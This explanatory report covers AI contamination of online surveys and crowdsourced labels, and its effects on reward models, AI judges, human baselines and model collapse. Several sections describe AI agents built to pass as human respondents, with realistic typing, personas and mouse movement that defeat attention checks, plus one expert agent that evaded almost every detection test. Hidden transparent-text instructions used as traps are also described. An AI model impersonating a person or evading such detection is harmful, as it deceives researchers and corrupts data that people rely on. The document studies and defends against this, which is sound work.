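But a platform's data can include many responses from agents even if every panel member is a real person, because a person can pass every identity check and then hand each survey to an agent.

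### People who get help from a model

A small study in 2023 first drew attention to the problem. According to Xu and Malkin, Veselovsky and colleagues used a classifier and keystroke logs to estimate that 33–46% of MTurk workers had used a language model to summarise a text. Summarising is especially easy to hand over to a model, since the worker can paste in the text and copy out the summary, so the estimate is a poor guide to other kinds of work. Models and workers' habits have also changed since then.

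Another approach is to ask people. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of surveyed Prolific participants said they had used a model to help them answer open-ended questions. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about two-thirds of the roughly 800 respondents said they had never done this, about a quarter did it sometimes, and fewer than 10% did it very often. The researchers promised that admitting it would not affect eligibility for future studies, but some people may still have hidden their use.

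The 34% is a share of participants, and the share of answers written with AI would be lower. If 25% of participants used AI for one written answer in five and another 9% used it for nine in ten, about 13% of all written answers would involve AI.

Behaviour can reveal AI use that people don't admit. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, logged copying and pasting on a page with an open-ended question and found that 45% of their Prolific participants did one or both. Some answers obviously came from a model, such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But people also copy and paste for other reasons, such as moving their own draft from another window, so the 45% is closer to an upper limit on pasted AI answers than an estimate of them. It also leaves out anyone who retyped an answer from another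 device.

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy. They recorded keystrokes, pasting and switches between browser tabs, and inspected every response by hand. Under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk showed signs of AI help with at least one written answer. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, even though each version of the survey had only about 50 participants. The exact figures are less certain, because Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used a model. They also could not distinguish people who had only polished their own answers with AI from people who had generated the whole text, so they counted both.

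In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 44 of the 100 researchers with relevant experience had seen AI-generated answers in their data, as had 60% of those with more than five years' experience. These figures do not measure how much of the data was AI-generated, because a researcher who noticed one such answer counts the same as one who noticed a thousand. They also depend on what researchers can recognise. The most common clues were a typical AI style and an unusually fast finish, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Nine of the 155 researchers surveyed said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, which had not asked them to avoid it.

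### An agent that passes for a person

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent to test whether AI could complete a survey undetected. One part of the program read each page and operated the controls, while OpenAI's o4-mini model chose the answers. For each run, the program drew a new persona with an age, income, education level and home state, and recorded its answers so that later ones would be consistent. It paused for as long as such a person might need to read each page, moved the mouse, and typed one key at a time, making and correcting typos.

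The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless participants and simple bots. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI systems to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It was less convincing on general knowledge, identifying about 75% of American state capitals, which Westwood thought unrealistically high for a typical person. Its answers still partly fit its personas, with scores ranging from 30% for those who had not finished high school to 96% for those with postgraduate degrees.

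After this experiment, researchers can no longer treat a passed attention check as evidence that a person answered. But Westwood tested the agent on his own surveys, so the experiment does not show how many agents are in anyone else's data. He wrote that nobody had a precise measure of the problem.

Leib Litman, who co-founded the survey company CloudResearch, told the Association for Psychological Science for *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* that his company can identify AI agents almost perfectly from how they move the mouse and how long they take. Westwood replies that his agent imitates such behaviour.

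Litman's own research points to a weakness in the vault. He and his colleagues studied MTurk accounts with a record of poor data, which many researchers had blamed on bots. Shown pictures of objects such as an aubergine, 96% of the respondents gave the names used in Indian English, and video interviews showed that the respondents were real people. Litman also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker accounts. Someone running an AI agent could also buy an account and use its existing history, which a new account would lack.

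Anyone can answer a survey that recruits through a public link. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that opened in September 2025 and was expected to attract about 60 people through professional networks and social media. It had 32 responses after three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334. The researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses, but they could not be sure, and older scripted bots can also produce a surge like this.

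### How many agents are in the panels?

The largest attempt to count AI agents is *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), led by Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific. His team recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 groups from 10 platforms. Their software flagged 11–16% of responses on MTurk and 1% or less everywhere else. The flagged responses looked more like the work of older kinds of bots than of AI agents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, they showed poor comprehension and consistency, whereas three chatbots that the team ran on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. The team concluded that careless or dishonest people damage survey data far more than agents do.

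Prolific funded the study and owns the detection tool. It also sells access to human participants, so it benefits from a low count. In a validation test, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. But the 125 surveys came from only five agents, one of them Prolific's own, so the test gives little evidence of whether the tool would catch an agent built to evade detection. Westwood, who declined an invitation to work on the study, objects that outsiders cannot verify the result because Prolific has not let them use the tool.

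Westwood's own field evidence has also drawn criticism. In a 2026 reply to other researchers, he and Samuel Frederick argued that contamination was real and substantial, based on an audit of typing speed and pasting on one platform. Rothschild and colleagues object that they did not publish their questionnaire, sampling method or analysis, and apparently did not take the usual steps to discourage AI use, which would have inflated the contamination rate they found. The journal PNAS rejected this criticism in May 2026. Gordon co-wrote the criticism, and Rothschild used to advise Prolific.

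Their financial ties don't affect the main point, which is that fast typing and pasting can come from people using a chatbot as well as from agents. An audit based on these signs therefore cannot show that agents have entered a panel. The complaint about precautions is weaker, because many existing data sets come from researchers who took none. The demand for openness applies equally to Prolific's tool.

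*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far, because the researchers published their data and tried their tests on people they could see. They gave a survey containing 12 tests for AI to 211 people in person and to several agents. Five of the tests caught many agents but hardly any people. One checked for unnatural typing, and another used questions that models can answer but people generally can't. Two hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read, and the last was Google's reCAPTCHA.

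Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five tests, while every commercial agent given simple instructions failed at least one. Among the seven online platforms, 6% of Prolific respondents failed, which was not significantly higher than the in-person rate. The rate was between 9% and 20% on five other platforms and 41% on MTurk.

These estimates seem to contradict one another until one looks at what each team counted.

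| Study | What it counted | MTurk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Signs of AI help with at least one written answer | Over 80% | Under 10% (Prolific only) |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Failure on at least one of five tests for AI | 41% | 6% to 20% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Agents or bots that Prolific's tool detected | 11–16% | 1% or less |

Xu and Malkin would count a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer. The same person might fail one of the five tests, but should not trigger a tool that looks for agents. The figures decrease in that order, as expected if most contamination comes from people who get help. The studies also used different questions and samples, so what they count may not explain the whole gap. All three found that MTurk was much worse than the rest. It stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, but researchers still use data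 collected there.

All these counts could have missed more sophisticated agents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues invited experts to build agents that would evade detection. Their tests caught every agent whose designer had not seen the survey. One designer who knew the tests built an agent that passed every test other than reCAPTCHA, which it did not try to evade. But the agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

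That is a good reason to think few such agents were answering low-paying surveys in 2026, but it is less reassuring for skilled work. At $40 an hour, a 45-minute task pays $30, which would leave a large profit even for an agent as expensive as this one. The agent would still have to do the work well enough for the client to accept it.

### Prevention and its limits

Asking people not to use AI is free, and Velutharambath and colleagues found that it was the most common precaution among researchers who had seen AI use in their data. But Rilla and colleagues cite later work by Veselovsky's team in which up to 24% of workers still used a model despite being asked not to. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among the 50 Prolific participants they had asked to avoid it, but fewer than five in 50 had used it without that request, so the difference could be due to chance. Rilla and colleagues add that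 a reminder about AI may make participants suspect that others in the study are bots, which could change how they behave.

Researchers can also make AI harder to use, for example by blocking copy and paste or showing the instructions as an image. Veselovsky's team found that these measures reduced AI use but did not end it. A worker can still retype an answer or give a model a screenshot. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on MTurk, data quality fell, perhaps because people who would have pasted a fluent answer typed a careless one instead.

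Hidden instructions and typing records can detect AI use after the fact, but researchers need to test these methods on real people first. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues rejected seven tests, and more than 16% of the people they tested in person failed some of them. A researcher who relied on those tests would discard many honest answers and might wrongly report that bots were widespread. Hidden text can also cause blind participants to fail if their screen readers read it aloud. The one agent that evaded detection had a designer who knew the tests, so the team advises researchers to keep changing them.

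Even the five good tests leave some doubt about individual participants. If 2.4% of honest participants fail and every agent does, nearly 40% of those who failed on Prolific were honest, but only about 4% of those who failed on MTurk. A researcher might reasonably drop everyone who failed from an analysis, but refusing to pay them is harder to justify on Prolific, where so many may have done the work themselves. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI use, 25 excluded the answers from their data and 17 rejected workers' submissions. Six kept at least some of the answers without marking them, so their results may include AI text treated as human.

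Live video interviews give the most assurance that a person is answering, but they take far more staff time, and some participants will not want a stranger to record their face or voice.

### Evidence from AI development itself

Most of this research concerns surveys, but some kinds of data used in AI research are probably at greater risk of containing AI-written text. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review, puts reported use of language models at close to a third in text-heavy crowd work. Writing demonstrations and test questions is this kind of work.

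Contamination is harder to detect in preference data and safety labels than in written answers. A rater can paste two answers into a chatbot, ask which is better, and click on the one it picks. The click has no writing style or typing rhythm for a detector to examine, and if the rater uses a phone, the task page will not register any copying either. The estimates for written answers therefore do not apply to ratings, where the true rate could be higher or lower.

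To test an AI system, Goel and colleagues asked experts to choose the better of two AI-written research plans and give reasons. In a pilot, they caught one annotator using a language model. They then added warnings to the instructions and told the annotation company to enforce a strict ban on language models. They also hid an instruction in white text in the document to include the phrase "light-weight to create" in the written justification. This trap has the same limits as the phrases ICML hid in its papers.

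The case shows that using a specialist annotation service does not guarantee human judgment, even for work that needs expertise. It can't show how often such services fail to provide it. In a small study, though, even one expert can affect a noticeable share of the data. In Goel and colleagues' final test, three experts assessed each of 100 pairs of plans, with 45 minutes for each assessment. The 25 experts averaged 12 assessments each, so one who secretly relied on a model would have contaminated about 4% of the data.

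We can't infer a commercial annotation company's rate of AI use from a survey panel's. Annotation companies can interview their workers, watch their screens and dismiss anyone they catch, and a worker with a well-paid long-term contract has more to lose than someone doing a $1 survey. But the tasks are longer and more tiring, the pay is high enough to justify the cost of a capable agent, and people who compare chatbots' answers all day know very well how to use one. Neither the platform audits nor the survey of researchers shows whether the deterrents or the incentives are stronger. A developer that buys preference data would have to test its own supplier to find out.

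## What does hidden AI input do to AI training and evaluation?

Hidden AI answers in human data can train a model to match another model's preferences, and can make automated evaluation look closer to human judgment than it is. Simple arithmetic shows how both could happen, and one experiment has produced the second effect, though the people in it could see the AI suggestions. Researchers can still only infer whether undisclosed AI labels have harmed any widely used model. Developers also put AI judgments into training data on purpose, often with good results.

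### How a reward model learns

A developer cannot ask people to judge every answer that a chatbot produces during training. Instead, people compare a limited number of answers in pairs, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

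probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores 1 point more than B, it is about 73%, and if A scores 2 points more, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices in the data as well as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The data don't record how a rater chose, so a label copied from a chatbot counts as much as a person's own.

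### A preference that reverses

Suppose that people who compare a flattering answer with a correct one choose the flattering one 45% of the time. The reward model will then score the correct answer slightly higher, by 0.20 points. Now suppose that a language model would choose the flattering answer 80% of the time, and that 30% of the labels secretly come from it. The share of labels that favour flattery becomes:

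0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 80% = 55.5%

The flattering answer now scores 0.22 points higher than the correct one, although people's preferences have not changed. In this example, the flattering answer scores higher once AI supplies more than one label in seven.

Careless raters do less damage than raters who use AI. If 30% of the labels were random clicks, 46.5% of all labels would go to the flattering answer, and the correct answer would still score higher. Random clicks can only move the result towards 50%, while AI labels move it towards whichever answer the model tends to choose.

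Collecting more data helps with random clicks but not with AI labels. Chance typically shifts the observed share by about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 labels and by about 0.16 with 100,000, so a larger data set with random clicks shows more clearly that people prefer the correct answer. AI labels have a common bias that does not average out, so the observed share in a contaminated data set settles at 55.5% as the data set grows, and the developer becomes more confident in the wrong conclusion.

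Training the chatbot can then exaggerate the error. The flattering answer scores higher in every such comparison, so a chatbot that only maximised its score would always flatter, even though only 55.5% of the labels favoured flattery. Developers usually limit how much this training can change a chatbot's behaviour, which reduces the effect.

All these percentages are invented, and other numbers would give different results. If the model had the same preferences as people, its labels would change nothing. If people chose the flattering answer 55% of the time and the model only 20%, a 30% share of AI labels would lower the overall rate to 44.5% and make the reward model favour the correct answer. The real share of AI labels may also be far below 30%. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes such submissions as uncommon in online research,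 although preference data may differ.

### Why the usual checks can mislead

Attention checks often expose random clicking, but someone who copies a capable model's answers will usually pass them, as Westwood's survey agent did.

Another common check is to measure how often two raters choose the same answer, on the assumption that careful people will agree more than careless ones. Researchers also use human labels to test AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' output. A judge that usually agrees with people can replace them in later tests.

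Suppose two people choose the same answer 70% of the time, and an AI judge agrees with people equally often. Also suppose that when raters copy their labels from a similar model, those labels match the judge, and one another, 95% of the time. The table shows what a researcher would measure if 30% of the labels were random, or if 30% came from AI.

| Measured agreement | People only | 30% random clicks | 30% AI labels |
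|---|---|---|---|
| Between two raters | 70% | 60% | 72% |
| Between the AI judge and the labels | 70% | 64% | 77.5% |

Random clicking lowers both figures, so the researcher can tell that something is wrong. AI labels raise both, so a developer that required 75% agreement would approve this judge even though it agrees with people only 70% of the time.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured an effect of this kind in an experiment where 410 crowd workers labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them after seeing a language model's suggestions. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. The researchers then graded models against these labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed labels and wrong ones. On some labels, models scored up to 0.56 higher than they did against labels from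 people who had worked without AI. The workers could reject any suggestion, so someone who copies every answer would probably shift the labels further.

Hidden AI use adds to the problems with human labels, but these labels can be a poor standard even without it. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers adopted agreement with people as the main test of AI judges without establishing that the human judgments measured the right thing. In one popular benchmark, people rated the fluency of summaries from 1 to 5 while comparing five at a time. Later studies asked AI judges to rate fluency on scales ranging from 1–3 to 1–100, or gave them different definitions of fluency. The paper also cites work showing that agreement can look artificially high when people are unsure of their labels.

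Some methods for cleaning data could make the bias worse. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, several of which use AI judges or reward models to find labels that look wrong. Deleting suspect labels generally worked better than reversing them. The most consistent method deleted a label when most of six reward models disagreed with it. On one data set, this raised the average score of the trained chatbot's answers from 6.0 to 7.3.

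But another reward model gave those scores, and GPT-4o judged the direct comparisons between chatbots. If these evaluators share a bias with the models that cleaned the data, the results will look better than people would judge them to be. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels from raters who didn't use AI, with 450 favouring a flattering answer and 550 favouring the correct one. An AI judge prefers the flattering answer in 80% of the pairs, regardless of what the raters chose, and the developer deletes every label the judge disagrees with. That leaves 360 labels for flattery and 110 for the correct answer, so the share favouring flattery rises from 45% to 77%.

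### Finding raters who copy a model

Peer prediction methods score raters by how well their answers predict those of other raters. They need neither written text nor known answers. Simple versions fail if several people copy the same model, because the copiers' answers predict one another very well.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the approach to deal with this. The developer uses a model to label the same questions, then looks for agreement between raters that the model's labels cannot explain.

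For example, suppose the developer's model chose answer A in 100 pairs. Most people would choose A in 60 of them and B in the other 40, and each honest rater agrees with the majority 90% of the time. Two honest raters will then agree on the same pair 82% of the time, but one rater's answer on one pair will match the other's answer on a different pair only about 51% of the time. The difference of 31 percentage points is their score, and it shows that both are responding to something in the answers that the model's choices don't reflect.

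When the model chose A, a rater who copies it always chooses A. Honest raters choose A for 58% of these pairs, so the copier agrees with them 58% of the time whether they rate the same pair or different pairs, and scores zero. Two copiers always agree in both comparisons, so they also score zero. The full method repeats this for the pairs where the model chose B and averages the results.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons that Prolific workers had made between chatbot answers. They replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4's labels, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The method distinguished original workers from cheaters with an AUROC of 0.85. Four other methods scored 0.65 to 0.70, and in the worst tenth of trials they did worse than chance. On social media comments that people had labelled as hateful,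 offensive or toxic, the new method was only slightly better than the best older one.

An AUROC of 0.85 is too low to justify refusing to pay someone. Some of the original workers scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had harder questions or were also cheating. The scores are more useful for deciding whose work to check or for comparing two suppliers.

The method also works less well if the developer's model doesn't resemble the one that raters copy, because the copiers will still seem to share independent information. Zhang and colleagues suggest trying several models and using each rater's lowest score. If only a few people cheat, or each uses a different model, older methods that look for outliers can do just as well. Raters who form their own opinion and then combine it with the model's are harder to catch, and detecting them may require many questions with known answers.

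If AI is much better than people at a task, the method could reward mistakes, because those may be what honest raters have in common beyond the model's answers. The test used GPT-4 and older or smaller models. Newer models may predict human preferences more closely, which would leave less agreement beyond the model's answers for the method to detect.

### Human baselines

If the people who set a human baseline secretly use AI, they will look more capable than they are, and the AI system will look less impressive by comparison.

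*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, rates AI models by how long skilled people take to do the tasks the models can complete. Suppose a model completes half of the tasks that take an unaided person four hours. If the people who set the baseline had secretly used AI and finished in two hours, METR would have credited the model with only two-hour tasks. METR recorded participants' screens and removed attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

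Underestimating AI in this way matters most when researchers test for dangerous abilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological knowledge, warns that a baseline from poorly motivated or poorly equipped people could make a model look riskier than it is. Hidden AI help makes the model look less risky than it is, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The standard asks developers to report how much time people had and which resources they could use.

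Experiments that compare people with and without AI have a similar problem, because people in the group without AI may use it anyway. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve online and randomly offered some of them an AI assistant. An estimated 13% of those not offered the assistant used AI. If they gained as much from it as the group offered the assistant, a simple comparison of the two groups would show only 87% of the true benefit.

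Preventing hidden AI use in a control group takes much more than asking participants not to use it. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), participants came to a laboratory for four-hour sessions, five days a week, over eight weeks. The researchers gave them laptops and phones and blocked all known AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries in search engines. Control participants could read online forums but not post in them. The trial found that AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. Without these precautions, that result would have meant little, because widespread AI use in the control group could also have produced it.

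Some people now refuse to work without AI. In August 2025, METR began an experiment with 57 experienced software developers, who chose more than 800 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that more developers than before were declining to take part, and that 30% to 50% of participants had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

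This selection hides part of AI's effect. Suppose every task takes two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for half of the tasks but doesn't speed up the rest. AI then saves 25% of the total time. If developers hold back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment will show a saving of only 17%. METR estimated savings of 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero, and METR believes the true savings are probably larger.

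The developers were open about this, so it is not a case of contamination. But it suggests that baselines from people working without AI will become harder to collect, and that those who accept such work may increasingly be either unusual or tempted to break the rules.

Researchers can instead allow AI and say so. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) compared an AI agent with two people per task who were free to use Claude Code, a programming assistant. The agent did worse than the better of the two on most tasks. Readers know that the study compares an AI working alone with a person working with AI. That may be the more useful comparison for an employer, but it doesn't show how the agent compares with a person working alone.

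### What published evaluations report

Readers of AI research can rarely tell how well the researchers guarded against hidden AI use. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu et al., 2026) examined 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long AI-written texts. It checked for 20 details that another team would need to repeat or interpret the evaluation, such as the instructions and the number of raters. Half of the papers reported seven or fewer. About 65% did not report where the raters were recruited. This matters because signs of AI use were far more common on MTurk than on Prolific. Only 6% described filtering out poor data.

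Mei and colleagues recorded 37 pieces of information about each paper, but not whether raters used AI. Their audit therefore cannot show how many researchers banned AI or checked for it.

Among papers that gave the number of raters, the median was three. If three raters share the work equally and one copies a model's answers, a third of the labels come from AI, slightly more than in the examples above. One person can therefore bring the AI share to 30% in a typical academic evaluation, though a share that high may be unlikely across a large data set.

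### Using AI feedback on purpose

Developers pay to generate AI labels because the labels are sometimes useful. In 2022, Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a method in which a model's own judgments about harmlessness replaced human ones in training. Some of the strongest evidence that AI can improve preference data comes from Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI.

The dataset started with about a million pairs of answers. People checked some of the labels under strict rules, and language models labelled the rest, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. Reward models and language models then sorted through tens of millions of further pairs without human help. The final training set contained 26 million pairs, and the best of the resulting models beat every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks.

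Liu and colleagues also tested the first round of this process in more detail. Their starting reward model averaged 71.0 on benchmarks. The score rose by 0.4 points when people chose which extra data to use after seeing only the conversation and the two answers. It rose by 1.1 points when they also saw AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, and by 3.2 under the full rules, which let people use search engines and language models. In a separate comparison, language models working without people added 0.1 points.

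People with AI tools did much better than people without them. The gain of 0.4 could be due to chance, because the three groups of data already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, but a gain of 3.2 is too large for that. The full rules also added search engines and detailed instructions, so AI may not explain all of the improvement. The AI-only result also depends on which models did the labelling, and newer ones might do better.

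Liu and colleagues let raters use AI but required a person to make the final judgment, using a search engine to check facts and a model to run any code. This help differs from contamination because the developer chooses the tools, sets the rules and knows which labels a person checked. If a rater secretly gives the whole task to AI, the developer unknowingly gets something closer to the AI-only labels.

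Using AI at scale also makes the remaining human labels more important. In Liu and colleagues' process, a small set of human-checked labels guided the language models and determined which reward model to keep. If the raters checking that set had secretly copied a biased model's answers, the bias could have spread to millions of other labels.

### When does it matter who made a label?

For some labels, the developer can check the answer without knowing where it came from. If a program passes thorough tests or a proof passes a formal check, whether a person or an AI wrote it makes little difference to its value as training data. Hidden AI use may still waste money, but it won't necessarily make the model worse.

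For other labels, the only correct answer is what people think. A developer that wants to know whether users find a reply patronising, or which jokes offend a particular community, needs those people's own reactions. A language model can predict them, perhaps accurately, but the developer cannot check this without asking some real people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that raters' judgments become the "human preferences" that guide a model's training. If some of those judgments come from a model, the developer may wrongly believe it has consulted a community.

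Whether a judgment came from a person or an AI also matters when people are supposed to catch an AI's mistakes. Two models may miss the same kind of error, such as a subtle mistake in a confident answer. A person might notice it, but probably not if they ask a model for the verdict. A developer could reasonably use AI for most labels and pay for closely supervised human work on a smaller set, chosen to include questions where models and people tend to disagree.

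### Model collapse

A longer-term concern is model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the previous one's output and gradually loses the accuracy and variety of the original human data. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024) by repeatedly training a small language model on text from its predecessor. The output became steadily worse, but the decline was much smaller when each round of training included 10% of the original human text.

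Keeping the original data helps because errors can otherwise build up from one round of training to the next. Suppose that a program estimates the average height of a population from 100 people, with a typical error of 1 cm. It then generates 100 artificial heights around its estimate, discards the real ones and makes a new estimate from the artificial heights. Every round adds a new error to the old ones, and after 100 rounds the typical error is 10 cm.

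If the program instead adds each batch of artificial heights to all the earlier data, including the real heights, each new batch has less influence than the last. The typical error then never exceeds about 1.3 cm, however many rounds the program runs. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple statistical model in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), and found that keeping the earlier data also prevented collapse in experiments with language models.

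These experiments show that collapse can happen when AI output replaces human data. Developers usually combine old and new data instead, filter it, and often choose synthetic examples for their quality. Models have also kept improving while AI text has spread across the web. The evidence therefore falls well short of showing that hidden AI text will cause large commercial models to collapse.

A developer can store text from before ChatGPT's release and be fairly sure that people wrote it. But comparisons of a new chatbot's answers have to be collected after the chatbot is built, from people who can now ask another chatbot which answer is better.
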